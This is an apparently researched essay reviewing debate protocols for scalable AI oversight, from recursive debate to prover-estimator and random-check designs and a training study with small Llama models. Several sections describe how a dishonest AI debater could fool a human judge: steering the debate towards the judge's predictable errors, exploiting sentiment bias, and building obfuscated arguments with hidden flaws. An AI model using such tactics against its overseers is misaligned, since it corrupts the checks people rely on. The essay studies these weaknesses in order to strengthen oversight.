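*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a debate can grow too long for a person to follow. The persuasion experiments suggest that asking the judge about one small claim would help, since the mock jurors relied less on credentials when the testimony was simple. This is an inference, because none of those experiments split an argument into smaller claims. A judge who can't follow the program can still look up a version number, and a short claim leaves little room for padding, jargon or a string of citations.

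The small claim also has to help decide which answer is right. The debate about the train could end on an accurate textbook quotation, and the wrong answer would still win. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, which covers their 2020 tests of debate with people. Dishonest debaters could make claims that were all true but misleading when taken together. The researchers therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported, and the honest debater could steer the debate to that question. Answering it is closer to judging a whole argument, so cues may matter more when a debate ends there.

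### Steering the judge towards its mistakes

A judge of small claims can still be biased. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the 10,000 claims. If the claim were picked at random, only one verdict in 100 would be wrong. But a debater who can predict the judge's 100 mistakes and steer the debate to one of them will get a wrong verdict far more often. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry that when AI agents do safety research, the mistakes left in their work will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

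In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who always rate claims with a positive sentiment as probable and claims with a negative one as improbable. Even the shortest claim can convey positive or negative sentiment, so a debater who both writes the small claims and picks which one to pursue can exploit this bias.

Irving replied that the problem arises before the debate. A debate is a shortcut for checking every small claim, so if the judge's biases would spoil the full check, the debate can't be trusted either. Irving called this a big issue, particularly because many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

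### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. The critic may therefore overrule the judge on any questions it chooses, up to a share ε of the total. The proposer can win only with an argument that would survive errors in the worst possible places. The critic can defeat an argument that rests on one claim by overruling the judge on that claim, but overruling the judge on a few claims may not defeat an answer with several independent lines of support.

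To keep the critic's decisions from changing during the debate, Irving suggests saving a copy of it at the start. The copy decides which rulings to overrule, and developers test it on sample questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

Developers also have to decide whether the error rate ε refers to the questions people normally face or to the ones trained debaters choose, where errors may be far more common. They can observe which questions debates reach, but assuming a low error rate on those questions assumes away much of the problem.

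The commenter Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. Irving suggested comparing the judge's answers with those of larger, more expert teams, or raising ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lowering it slightly. The second method sets ε by its effect on useful work, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

Wei Dai's other objection seems more serious. The claims that bear on any one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible claims, so the critic could overrule the judge on every one of them and still stay within its limit. Even an honest proposer would then lose. Irving's reply didn't address this.

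A judge's errors may also depend on credibility cues. If the judge accepts some false claims only when a debater words them confidently, an estimate of ε from plainly worded questions would be too low.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Recursive debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw. They called these obfuscated arguments.

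Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest proposer says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess a range. The proposer divides that range further, and they repeat this until they reach a single number that the judge can test by division. That number is almost certainly not a factor, so the judge correctly accepts the proposer's last claim, and the proposer wins even though RSA-2048 isn't prime.

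A more careful judge would not have helped. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accordingly lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because the critic could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they knew of no way to distinguish these from honest arguments.

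Honest arguments can be just as long and just as dependent on every step. In one of them, the widest disagreement about any small claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Small gaps like this compound over a long argument. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 29%. To side with the honest debater on a single step, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. When the two sides are this close, even a weak cue could decide the verdict.

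### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer, or "prover", splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, or "estimator", estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one claim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat these steps with the chosen claim until the judge rules on the last one. The proposer gains reward if it correctly predicts the direction of the critic's error and loses reward if it is wrong.

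Suppose the proposer makes ten claims and exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on it immediately. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and the proposer gains 0.1. One time in ten, the claim is false and the proposer loses 0.9, so on average the proposer gains nothing from hiding the flaw. If all ten claims were true, the proposer would gain 0.1 every time.

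In longer debates, the protocol compares the critic's earlier estimate with its new ones in each round, and the rewards grow from round to round. A critic that doubts a true claim must eventually contradict itself or the judge, and an honest proposer then earns more than it has lost so far.

An honest proposer can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few bad studies won't change the conclusion that most do. A 30-step proof is unstable because a single wrong step invalidates it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator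 debate for fuzzier ones.

Barnes commented that the original 2025 version doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*. That seems fair, since the original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects many of both. But it does remove the incentive to hide a flaw, which is the more important half of the problem for safety.

Honest debaters can make an argument stable by finding enough independent evidence, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Ten papers that reuse one dataset look like ten pieces of evidence but may be worth little more than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

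The proof shows that a suitable critic exists and needs only moderately more computation than the proposer, but developers can't construct this critic because the procedure for doing so requires the right answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct the main theorem of an earlier version, because their definition of stability had introduced an error.

### What the October 2026 protocol guarantees

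In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replace the probabilities with random checks. The proposer splits its claim into parts and states which are true. If the critic can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic draws one part at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that part.

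Suppose a conclusion needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 support it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a critic who picks one at random has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one. If the proposer claims only 50 papers, one false claim could overturn the majority, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

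With a one in four chance at each of three levels, a single debate catches a false answer at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises the chance of catching it to 99%, whereas checking every small claim would take nearly a million rulings.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average, and each side does best by playing honestly whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same kind of argument if the only way to learn the judge's views is to ask.

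However, the theory treats the judge's answer about a small claim as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier formal analyses of debate do the same. A judge who accepts a claim because of its confident tone is therefore right by definition, so the guarantee does not protect against credibility cues.

Even random errors would matter. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest proposer has only about a 5% chance of winning all 293 debates. Developers could allow a few losses, but a dishonest proposer could still write false claims that the judge tends to accept, and a dishonest critic could still choose a true claim that the judge tends to reject.

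### What happened in training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, on prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in many earlier debate experiments. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

Neither debater clearly learned its role. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The proposer barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The table shows how Guan and Hou match these results to the theory's assumptions.

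| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The critic gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors varied widely, with no consistent improvement |
| The proposer splits claims in a stable way | The smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| Each side learns the best response to the other | The proposer hardly changed |
| The judge's rulings are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

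Judge error was therefore one of the suspected causes, but the experiment didn't isolate it. Guan and Hou think badly split claims made the judge's rulings noisier, which made it harder for the critic to learn. Their first recommendation for future work is to use small claims that software can check, and to train the debaters only once the rulings are stable.

The evidence doesn't establish Guan and Hou's claim that the failure reflects a structural mismatch between the theory and how models learn, and not just small scale. A model that can't split a claim coherently would struggle with any recursive protocol. Guan and Hou acknowledge that small models and shallow debates probably contributed, and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments. The proposer also learned too little to show whether a competent one would exploit a biased judge. Researchers could test this by giving the judge a known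 bias and seeing whether a stronger proposer learns to steer debates towards it.
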